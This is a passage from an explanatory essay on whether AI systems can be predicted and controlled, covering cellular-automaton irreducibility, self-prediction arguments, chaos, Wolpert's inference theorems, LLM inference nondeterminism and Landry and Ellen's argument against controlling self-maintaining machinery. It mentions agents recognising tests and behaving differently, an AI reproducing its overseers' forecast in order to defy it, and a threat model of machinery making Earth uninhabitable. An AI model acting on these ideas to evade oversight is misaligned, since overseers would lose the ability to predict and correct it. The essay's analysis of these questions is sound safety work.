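Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells whose colours all update together, step by step, under one fixed rule. In *elementary* automata, the simplest kind, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named by the number its eight new colours form when read as binary digits.

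In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Let 1 stand for black, 0 for white, and ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let *a*ₖ be the starting colour of the cell *k* places to the right of the one we care about, with negative *k* for places to the left.

- After one step, our cell has the colour *a*₋₁ ⊕ *a*₁.
- After two steps, it has the colour (*a*₋₂ ⊕ *a*₀) ⊕ (*a*₀ ⊕ *a*₂). The two copies of *a*₀ cancel, which leaves *a*₋₂ ⊕ *a*₂.
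- The same cancellation happens at every doubling, so after 4 steps only the cells 4 places away matter, after 8 steps only those 8 places away, and so on.

A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps replace a million steps. A cell's colour after a million steps therefore depends on just 128 cells of the starting row.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30, though it looks no more complicated. A cell turns black if its left neighbour is black and the other two cells are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Starting from a single black cell, the column below that cell begins 1101110011 and shows no pattern. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an amateur project's page on the problem, reports that the column passes the standard tests of randomness and that the software Mathematica used the rule for many years to generate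 random integers.

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) asked whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever starts to repeat. According to MathWorld, an online mathematical encyclopedia, he offered $10,000 each for answers to this and two other questions: whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and how much computation it takes to determine the column. MathWorld also describes a partial result by Erica Jen, who proved in 1990 that any two adjacent columns, taken together, never settle into a repeating sequence.

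Only the question about computation bears directly on irreducibility. A sequence that never repeats can still be easy to predict. One example is a sequence that is black at every square-numbered position (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and white elsewhere.

### How much anyone has proved

Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by how they behave. Some settle into a fixed state, some end in repeating or nested patterns, some look random, and some produce localised shapes that travel and collide. He conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He also holds that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems hard to model.

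In Rule 110, a cell turns black if it or its right neighbour is black, unless both neighbours and the cell itself are black. Matthew Cook used the travelling shapes in its patterns to prove that the rule is Turing-complete, so no program can decide, for every starting row, whether the pattern will ever settle down.

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld called Rule 110 the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*). Two years later, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they explained that they were using a weak definition, under which "irreducible" means the same as "undecidable". They chose it because people disagree about how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. But undecidability concerns a system's behavior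 over unlimited time. By itself, it doesn't determine how quickly someone could compute the state after a given number of steps, which is what a forecaster usually wants to know.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a definition of irreducibility that covers finite times, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) sets out a version of it. Let *f*(*n*) be the system's state after *n* steps, and consider the most efficient machine that computes *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*). Another machine *approximates* this one if it produces a series of intermediate results that a fixed program can convert into *f*(1), *f*(2) and the rest, with each conversion taking roughly no more time than the efficient machine spends per step. The function *f* is irreducible if every machine that computes *f*(*n*) approximates the efficient one. This means that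 every method must produce results that can easily be converted into each earlier state. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine can compute the *n*th state of such a system faster than by simulating it.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) explains why defining an irreducible system as one that nobody can predict faster than it runs would miss part of the idea. A method could take as long as the simulation and still reach the answer by a completely different route.

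*Explaining Emergence* lists Rule 110 among the systems whose irreducibility, under the stricter definition, nobody has yet rigorously demonstrated. Because Rule 110 is Turing-complete, no shortcut as drastic as Rule 90's can work for every starting row. Some computations provably take a very long time, and Rule 110 can carry them out without slowing them down too much. This is a worst-case result, so more modest shortcuts remain possible, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found one themselves. Many blocks of cells can appear in Rule 110 only early in a run, so after 21 steps a program that handles 21 cells at a time needs only about 3% of its full table of cases.

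Even a proof that a program is irreducible would show only that no one can find its result with less work than running it. A person with a copy of the program, the same input and a faster computer could still know the result before the original system reaches it.

### From automata to AI agents

Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without working through everything the solar system does in between, but ecologists can't do this for a forest, because each species changes the conditions under which the others live. The argument is that large neural networks are more like forests and brains than like planets, because training shapes them much as evolution shapes an animal. An agent built from such a network and acting in a changing environment is therefore probably irreducible, so the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it in that exact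 environment.

Interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's internal values how it produces its outputs. If the argument is right, they might be able to explain an action afterwards, but forecasting a new one would take as much computation as running the system. People who make this argument would rather rely on simple limits on what the system can do, supported by broad models such as those of game theory.

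Anyone who concludes that a system is irreducible because it is complicated is guessing. Nobody has proved irreducibility even for Rule 30, a cellular automaton defined by a table with eight entries, and a resemblance to biology does not prove that a network with billions of parameters is irreducible.

Developers also have an advantage over ecologists because they have an exact copy of the network and can run it on any input. But they don't have a copy of the world, so a test may not show how the agent will behave later. The agent may meet situations that no tester thought of, or it may recognise a test and behave differently in it. These limits on testing come from missing information about the environment as much as from irreducibility.

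Examining a system's rules can be useful even when the system is irreducible. Three of Rule 30's eight entries are enough to prove that the pattern from a single black cell grows by exactly one black cell on each side at every step. Anyone can therefore work out, without running the rule, that the two outermost cells of the pattern in the billionth row are black and that every cell beyond them is white. Reading the rule gives no known shortcut to the whole row, but it does answer these narrower questions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether they can answer useful narrow questions about language models in the same way.

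### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, reach a similar conclusion from the nature of reasoning. They hold that the problem of predicting AI systems is more basic than the problem of giving them good values. All safety work tries to keep outcomes inside some target set, such as "humanity survives" or "the system never lies to its operators", so somebody has to predict whether the system's actions will stay inside it. Their argument that nobody can do this for a highly intelligent system has three steps:

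1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has deliberated, because the result depends on weighing the reasons and nothing can replace the weighing.
2. A procedure for predicting whether a system is safe would have to be simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and so learn the result of its deliberation in advance.
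3. This contradicts step 1, so no such procedure exists.

Step 1 of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is close to the claim that thought is irreducible, though they do not use Wolfram's term. They defend the step as intuitively plausible but do not prove it.

The argument is flawed because steps 1 and 2 are about different predictions. A chess program that always picks from a list of legal moves can't predict which move it will choose until it has searched, but it can predict with certainty that the move will be legal. A safety procedure has to predict facts like the move's legality, and an agent that learned such a fact about itself would still have to do all its deliberating.

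The essay also concedes that people often predict their own choices with fairly high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts of safety. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when the stakes are this high, a forecast should come with a provable margin of error, and they doubt that anyone can provide one. They cite the good regulator theorem in support, but it applies only to optimal regulators.

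Kuhn later restated the case in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, where he described the self-prediction argument as inessential. One reader commented that most of the field had long ago given up on guarantees. Kuhn replied that his point was instead that training methods meant to instil good values don't make a system any more predictable, so nobody should feel safer because of them until someone can predict what the trained system will do.

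### Predicting a smarter agent

Another version of the argument, usually called Vinge's Principle after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that a lower intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. Yampolskiy gives a short proof in Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?* If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

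This proof works only if the person predicts unaided. A beginner with a second copy of a deterministic chess program can predict every move the first copy makes, and could win games by playing those moves, without becoming a master. The proof also shows only that the person can't predict *every* decision. Someone who can't follow a grandmaster's strategy may still be quite sure that the grandmaster will capture an undefended queen.

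As with the strong Go program, the result can be easier to predict than the moves. Yampolskiy's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would choose. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise increases with the gap in intelligence between predictor and system. That may be true of individual moves, but the more a program outclasses its opponent, the surer a spectator can be about who will win.

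Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its intermediate steps, but he still treats unpredictability as a reason AI can never be completely safe. Surprising moves alone don't support this, since a chess program can surprise everyone without being able to hurt anyone. His better reason is that there are many ways to reach any goal, and most have bad side effects. In chess only the result matters, but an AI system might cure a disease through experiments that kill hundreds of people. Someone who correctly predicted the cure would have missed the deaths, which matter more.

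Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to the chess reply at an earlier point. People who expect the Go program AlphaGo to move closer to victory are relying on its goal, and the objection is that they have no independent way of knowing what the goal is. The essay considers three accounts of what it means for a system to have one:

- **A goal is a summary of behaviour.** Rabbits want carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Nobody can then use the goal to predict the behaviour, because knowing the goal already requires knowing the behaviour.
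- **The system learns its goal in training.** A robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze may really have learned to prefer red ground. Given red paint, it might cover the floor with it. Finding out which goal it learned again requires predicting what it will do.
- **Engineers build the goal in.** Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the problem, but call it a technological fantasy for systems that get their abilities from training.

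This is a good answer to anyone who infers safety from a stated goal. It is less good against the chess reply, because people who had watched AlphaGo win expected it to win again based on its record, without needing to infer anything from its goal. That reasoning isn't circular, but it can fail when conditions change. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player, using an unusual encircling strategy that another program had found by searching for weaknesses.

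### Leaving out the detail

The main reply to Wolfram is that hardly anyone needs the full description of a system. Nobody can follow every molecule in a boiler, but engineers can predict its pressure. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether the same holds for cellular automata, using a procedure with three steps:

1. Divide the row of an automaton *A* into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a projection *P* that gives each possible block a single colour. Several different blocks get the same colour, so the projection loses information.
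3. Look for a simpler automaton *B* that predicts the projected colours. Running *A* for *N* steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running *B* for one step.

As an equation, the condition is

*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *B*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃)),

where *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are any three neighbouring blocks and *A*ᴺ gives what the middle one becomes after *N* steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld required the equation to hold exactly in every case, and did not count projections that give all blocks the same colour.

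Some of Rule 146's behaviour can be predicted without running it, even though its patterns seem random and it may be irreducible. If the row is divided into blocks of three cells, and a block is coloured black only when all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This works because three black cells in a row can arise in Rule 146 only from five in a row one step earlier. A solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so a stretch of 300 cells disappears after 150 steps. Changing a few cells elsewhere in the row may alter the fine pattern without limit, but it never affects this forecast.

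Some coarse descriptions capture things people care about. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, where black cells are cars that move right whenever the next cell is empty. Suppose an observer divides the cells into blocks of two and records only whether each block contains zero, one or two cars. The three colours that represent these counts follow a rule of their own, which describes traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

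Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 elementary rules in this way. The 16 they could not simplify were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for elementary rules that could serve as *B*, using every block size up to seven. Trying every projection for blocks of seven would have taken about 10²⁸ years at one per millisecond, but their method discards whole families of projections at once and ran on a laptop. It found 56 new simplifications, but none for the 16 rules. It is still not known whether these rules can be simplified at all.

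The figure of 240 needs some care because it includes Rule 110, which Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced to Rule 0, the rule that turns every cell white. They coloured a block of five cells black if it was 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so every block is white after the first step. Song and Grochow explain that a reduction to Rule 0 only ever means that some block can't occur. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called the Rule 110 example trivial.

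Israeli and Goldenfeld offered two better examples. The first is a Turing-complete automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Some entries in its rule table are free, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them so that the cell keeps its colour. A coarse version with four colours then tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. The second is an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is Turing-complete, but the digits alone are easy to predict because the letters never influence them. The factory computer with a robot arm behind a fence is built on the same principle.

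### Whether "causes no harm" is a coarse quantity

For AI safety, the coarse description has to include harm. Suppose an observer uses just two labels, "no harm so far" and "harm has happened". Once the second label applies, it always will. Whether a state with the first label leads to harm may depend on details that the label leaves out, and if so, the labels fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition. The observer then has to add more detail. For a boiler, a few quantities are enough, such as its pressure, its rate of heating and the position of its valve. For some other systems, the observer might have to keep adding detail until the description was almost as complete as the original.

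Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that observers can choose only among those. Harm is a category that people bring to the system, so it may not be one of the valid descriptions.

The trivial reductions matter here because "this block never occurs" has the same form as "this system never does harm". Israeli and Goldenfeld tested 10,000 random automata at each of many combinations of colours and block size. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with at least one block that can't occur after the first few steps approached 100%. But there is no reason to expect that block to be the harm people fear. If harm in Rule 110 meant the block 01010 appearing after the start, anyone could rule it out by working backwards through the eight entries in the rule's table. For some longer patterns, though, no program can decide for every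 starting row whether they will ever appear.

Proving that a system never does harm requires less than an exact coarse forecast. It only requires a label that applies to the starting state, applies to no harmful state, and, whenever it applies to one state, also applies to the next. The label can leave out any number of harmless states, just as a sound verifier can reject safe programs. For example, every attempt to coarse-grain Rule 30 has failed. But when Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, every cell more than *n* places from the centre is still white after *n* steps, so the system would be provably safe if harm meant a black cell outside that range.

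How hard it is to find such a label for an AI agent depends on what the agent can do. If its only output is the position of a valve that can't open far enough to cause damage, the label is easy to find. It is much harder to find for an agent that can send any message to anyone, because changing one digit in a prescription can make the dose fatal, and a description that keeps every such digit is no longer coarse.

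## The argument from physics: chaos, measurement and predictors inside the world

In the arguments from computability and irreducibility, the forecaster knows the system's exact starting state. Nobody knows the exact state of a physical system, because every measurement contains some error. Often the error hardly matters. For example, a clock set one second slow at noon will still be about one second slow at midnight. In a *chaotic* system, though, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Physicists call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

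### How long a forecast lasts

Let δ be the error in the first measurement, and let λ be the rate at which errors grow. While the error is still small, it is about δ exp(λ*t*) after a time *t*. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until δ exp(λ*t*) reaches Δ. Solving for *t* gives the prediction horizon:

*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A better instrument reduces δ, but δ appears only inside the logarithm. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the prediction horizon by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, however precise the first instrument was.

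A simple chaotic rule shows how little a forecast gains from better measurement. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Errors double at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Someone who knows the starting number to within 0.001 and can tolerate an error of 0.1 can forecast between six and seven steps ahead. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends that to between sixteen and seventeen steps, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, each thousandfold improvement would add about 20 days.

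The doubling rule shifts a number's binary digits one place to the left and drops the digit in front of the point. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) uses a related two-dimensional rule to explain why ordinary chaos is in one sense simple. Forecasting *t* steps ahead requires about *t* digits of the starting point, but the forecaster only has to look up the right digit. The repeating paths are also easy to list, because they start from numbers whose digits repeat.

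Some forecasts don't depend on those digits. For example, the number always stays between 0 and 1, and for almost every starting number, half of its values are below 0.5 in the long run.

### Systems whose fate is undecidable

A forecaster who knew every digit could predict the results of the doubling rule, but Moore designed systems that even this forecaster could not predict. The state of such a system is a string of binary digits that extends infinitely in both directions from a marked point. At each step, the rule reads a few digits beside the mark, then uses a finite table to determine what to replace them with and whether to move the string left or right.

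This makes the system equivalent to a Turing machine. The string holds the machine's tape, with the internal state written beside the mark, and moving the string has the same effect as moving the machine along the tape. The two halves of the string also give the two coordinates of a point in a square. The machine halts exactly when the point enters a certain region of the square, so no program can decide, for every starting point, whether the point will ever get there, even if the program is given the exact coordinates. Moore showed that a single particle could follow such a rule by bouncing between a finite number of curved mirrors, which stretch and squeeze the space of possible paths.

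These systems are harder to forecast than chaotic ones only over unlimited time, and over a limited time they can be easier. In one of Moore's examples, the string moves back and forth, so its net movement grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Forecasting 10,000 steps then requires about 100 digits of the starting point, compared with 10,000 for the doubling rule.

The proof also requires a particle whose position encodes infinitely many digits. Each extra binary digit doubles the precision needed. Halving a width of 10 centimetres 30 times gives roughly the width of an atom, so in a box that wide, a real ball's position could store only about 30 binary digits per coordinate.

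Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes later results of the same kind. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can tell, from a description of a material's particles, whether the material has an energy gap, meaning a minimum amount of energy needed to raise it out of its lowest energy state. In 2021 Eva Miranda and colleagues designed a fluid flow in which no method can decide whether a floating duck will ever reach a given region. All these systems involve something infinite, such as an endless grid of particles. Physicists may still be able to calculate the energy gap of copper, because the 2015 theorem rules out only a method that works for every material. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that the results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans".

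### Predictions that the predicted agent can defy

Another group of arguments concerns predictors that are part of the world they predict. Suppose a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to forecast which of two buttons an agent will press. The agent reads the slip and presses the other button. Whatever the predictor writes is wrong, even if everything involved is deterministic. The agent doesn't need free will, since a few wires and a switch could do the same. The proof of the halting theorem works the same way, with the program *G* doing the opposite of what the checker *D* predicts.

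Karl Popper published an early argument of this type in 1950. Izolda Takács reports that he derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's theorem. She concludes that determinism contradicts itself, but this is too strong, because an observer outside the world could correctly predict both what the predictor will write and that the agent will do the opposite, provided nobody inside could read the observer's predictions.

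Donald MacKay argued in the 1960s that an agent who believes a prediction about its own choice can make it false. *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) compares this agent to the contrary program in Turing's proof.

An agent can sometimes defy a prediction without seeing it. In Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the agent has the same data and abilities as the predictor, so it can repeat the predictor's calculation and then do the opposite. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument assumes both sides can finish calculating. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, which includes the agent's copy of the predictor's calculation. The more computing one side does, the more the other needs, and there may be no amount that is enough for both. An AI system could therefore defy its overseers'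 forecast in this way only if it had the time and computing power to reproduce the forecast before acting.

Overseers can also keep the forecast secret. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, suggests putting the prediction in a sealed envelope that the agent opens only after acting. The predictor could instead publish an encrypted commitment, which fixes the prediction without revealing it, and release the key later. Aaronson also objects more generally that no argument from self-reference can rule out one agent predicting a different one.

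Some predictions stay true even after everybody hears them. Suppose a museum knows that if it predicts *n* visitors for Saturday, some people will stay away to avoid the crowd and 900 − *n*/2 will come. If it predicts 600, then 600 will come. The contrary agent is hard to predict only because neither of the two possible predictions stays true once the agent hears it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If a bank's customers will all withdraw their money when they hear a forecast of a panic, and will leave it alone otherwise, both "panic" and "no panic" are accurate forecasts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a predictor can then control an agent by choosing which of the accurate forecasts to share. This is a danger if an AI system is predicting people, but it also means that revealing a forecast can increase the forecaster's control rather than reduce it.

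### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, replaced these stories with definitions and proofs. He criticised MacKay's claim that a prediction can't take account of the agent's learning it, because engineers do this routinely when they design adaptive controllers. His own results don't depend on chaos, on quantum physics or on how the predictor works. They use four definitions:

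- *U* is the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history *u* covers all of time.
- A *device* is a pair of functions, *X* and *Y*. *X*(*u*) describes how someone sets up the device in history *u*, including what they ask it. *Y*(*u*) is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.
- Γ is the fact that people want to know, such as tomorrow's highest temperature in Paris. It has at least two possible values.
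- The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" The answer must be correct in every history that contains that setup.

For every device, there is some fact that it cannot infer. The proof uses the device's own answer as that fact. Suppose the device is asked, "Is your answer no?" If it answers yes, its answer isn't no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it is also wrong. However the device is set up, the correct answer is always −*Y*(*u*), the opposite of the answer it gives.

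Wolpert shows that such a question can look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and never lead from two different states to the same one. Let *H* be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon tomorrow if the device displays "yes" at noon today. Suppose the device must answer, at noon today, whether the universe will be outside *H* at noon tomorrow. The universe will be outside *H* exactly when the device doesn't display "yes", so the device must be wrong. A faster computer doesn't help, and neither does storing the correct answer in the device beforehand. But the question is still about the device's own answer, so this failure is no reason to expect the device to fail on questions about anything else.

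A second theorem covers two devices. Wolpert calls devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other, so that setting up the first never restricts how someone can set up the second. Two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other:

1. Suppose device 1 infers device 2. It can then correctly answer "Is device 2's answer yes?", so some setup *x*₁ guarantees that *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
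2. Suppose device 2 also infers device 1. It can then correctly answer "Is device 1's answer no?", so some setup *x*₂ guarantees that *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups.
4. In that history *Y*₁ = *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁. This is impossible, because *Y*₁ is either +1 or −1.

If an AI system and its overseers are independent in this sense, they therefore can't both predict each other infallibly. The theorem doesn't show which side must fail, and it would allow the overseers to predict the system perfectly as long as the system couldn't do the same to them. Wolpert also proves that for any given fact, some possible device can infer it, so the facts that a device can't infer depend on the device, just as the programs that a halting checker fails on depend on the checker.

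Wolpert also proved a version for imperfect predictors. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. If two devices each have two equally likely setups, chosen independently, the product of their accuracies is at most ¼. Both could reach ½, for example, by always being right about one of the two possible questions and guessing on the other. If one reached 0.9, the other could not exceed about 0.28.

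The results extend to control because Wolpert defines control to include inference. A device controls Γ if it can force any chosen answer to any question about Γ and also displays that answer correctly. It follows that no device can control itself, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other. Under his weaker notion, *semi-control*, a device can force Γ to take any value but need not display anything about it. Even semi-control is more than safety requires, because an overseer needs to keep the system's behaviour among the harmless values and doesn't need to be able to force each harmful one.

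*On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) objects that Popper's and Wolpert's definitions suit the predictability of the world as a whole better than that of a particular process. Whether one AI system is safe is a question about a particular process.

### Quantum uncertainty and the speed of light

Aaronson thinks the real obstacle to predicting another agent is physical, because the predictor may be unable to gather enough information about it. Quantum physics makes this obstacle permanent for some systems. A particle never has both an exact position and an exact momentum, so δ can never reach zero, and every chaotic system has a maximum horizon. Improving a measurement from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of ten million, extends the horizon by only about 16/λ, and the measurement can't be improved much further.

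In standard quantum mechanics, some events are also random, such as the moment when a particular radioactive atom decays. Even complete knowledge of the present would not be enough to predict them. But the share of atoms in a large sample that will decay in a given time is easy to predict, like the share of heads in many coin tosses.

The speed of light limits how soon information can arrive. To be certain what will happen in a room one second from now, a forecaster would have to know the state of everything within 300,000 kilometres, because light from that distance could reach the room in time to affect it. Information from the edge of that region would take a second to arrive, which is too late for a forecast. In practice, few things that significantly affect a room travel that fast.

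The delay is a bigger problem for control. If an overseer is 10,000 kilometres from a computer, the overseer's response arrives at least 0.067 seconds after the computer acts. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes about 200 million cycles in that time. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by placing an automatic cut-off next to the computer.

### Whether noise reaches the computation

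An AI program is much easier to measure than the weather, because its code and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are digital data that can be read exactly.

The computer's circuits have thermal noise, but their design stops that noise from growing. A chip might represent 0 by 0 volts and 1 by 1 volt, with switches that treat anything below 0.4 volts as a 0. If noise raises a 0 to 0.05 volts, the next switch still treats it as a 0 and sends out a new signal close to 0 volts, which removes a disturbance that a chaotic system would have magnified. Larger disturbances occasionally get through, as when a cosmic ray flips a stored bit, and many computers keep extra check bits that let them find and repair such errors.

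Language models often give different answers to the same question, which might make users doubt this. Part of the variation is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one) and then usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

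Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the 0.1 in the first calculation is lost when the computer rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰. When the researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit. This was evidence against the view, held by many engineers, that the order varied by chance, depending on which of a chip's many processors finished first.

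The variation came from other users' requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides up its additions, so one person's answer can depend on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation, and its team built the remedy into SGLang, a program for running language models.

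To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 completions included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

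The researchers then rewrote the software so that it added numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. The new software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 after the researchers improved it.

Before the fix, the model behaved a little like a chaotic system. A rounding difference changed which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chose, and the texts then diverged. The rounding difference came from a design choice that engineers could reverse, not from quantum or thermal noise. With the fix, investigators can replay exactly what a model did if they have the same input, software and type of hardware. They still can't tell from this how the model will respond to a prompt that nobody has tried.

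### Holding a chaotic system within bounds

A deterministic computer still takes its input from a world that isn't predictable in detail. If a trading program reads weather reports, a change in the last digit of one report might lead it to place a different order. Nobody could have forecast that order a month in advance, even with a perfect copy of the program.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that near-total control of AGI is impossible even in principle. He describes the agent and its environment as complex dynamical systems that keep changing each other, so nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet or how it will behave there. He proposes aiming instead for "bounded alignment", in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, as with well-behaved humans and trained animals.

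The kind of feedback a thermostat uses can hold a chaotic system within bounds, so unpredictable surroundings alone don't support that conclusion. Suppose an engineer wants to keep a quantity at a target, but its distance from the target doubles at every step, as happens near zero under the doubling rule. The engineer can measure the distance with an error of at most 0.001, and at each step pushes the quantity back by twice the measured distance. This cancels the doubled distance except for twice the measurement error, so the quantity ends every step within 0.002 of the target for as long as the engineer continues. After the first step, no push needs to exceed 0.006. Without the pushes, a forecast based on one such measurement could be wrong by more than 0.5 after nine steps.

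In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a wide range of chaotic systems. Such a system passes close to many repeating paths but never stays on them. The controller waits until the system comes near a suitable path and then keeps it there with small adjustments. Sensitive dependence helps because a small push soon has a large effect.

The prediction horizon still matters to the engineer because it limits the time between corrections. If they measure and push only every fifth step, the quantity can drift as far as 0.032 from the target. If they do so only every tenth step, the error can grow as large as the whole range from 0 to 1 before the next push. Unforeseen disturbances widen these bounds but do not remove them. With a random kick of up to 0.01 at every step, for example, an engineer who corrects every step can still keep the quantity within 0.012 of the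 target.

The engineer in this example can measure the error and push hard enough to correct it. A drone's controller can do the same, measuring how far a gust has blown the drone off its planned path and using the motors to bring it back. Overseers of an agent that writes to thousands of people have no comparable measure of how close each message comes to doing harm. Feedback also works only on errors that can still be corrected, so the drone's path has to stay far enough from people that the strongest likely gust can't blow the drone into them before the next correction.

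## The argument that self-sustaining machines cannot be kept safe by correction

An engineer can hold a chaotic quantity near its target by measuring each error and correcting it in time. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems thinker, argues that this method cannot control machinery that maintains and rebuilds itself. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, has explained it to AI safety researchers in a series of forum posts. Both conclude that such machinery would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its makers gave it.

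### What would count as control

The page that introduces their research field, *Limits to Control*, defines its main terms roughly as follows:

- *Fully autonomous AI* is any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions from its environment, and so maintains itself, without needing people or other living things.
- *Safety* means that the AI's operations leave the surroundings within the range in which humans can survive.
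- *Long term* means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.
- A *fundamental limit* is an absolute limit on which states a system can reach. It comes from physics or from how the system passes signals, so better engineering can't remove it.

This definition of safety asks for very little. Machinery that kept every human in a cage would meet it.

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (Ellen, 2025) defines control, in the practical sense, as a repeated loop of the steps in its stricter definition: detect, model, simulate, compare and correct. The loop does not have to be perfect. It would be enough to guarantee, on sound grounds, that the chance of the AI causing human extinction stays below some acceptably low ceiling for about 500 years. To establish the conclusion, Ellen therefore has to show that people cannot achieve this level of control, not just that their control will always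 be imperfect.

### Five tasks that must all succeed

In a March 2023 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 181*), Landry named five things that anyone trying to make general AI safe must do. Ellen's post gives most of the reasons for thinking each one fails.

1. *Know the inputs.* Sensors pick up only a small part of what happens around them, with noise. Nobody can compute in advance what the world will feed into the system.
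2. *Model the inside.* The controller has limited storage, and the system keeps learning new code that the model would have to describe.
3. *Predict the outputs.* Small disturbances can grow into large ones, and some code may have no shortcut that gives its result sooner than running it.
4. *Compare the outputs with a standard of safety.* A list of forbidden words is easy to apply, but "kill bill" may refer to a film, a vote in parliament or a murder. The standard gets vaguer as the thing to be judged grows from a word to a whole economy.
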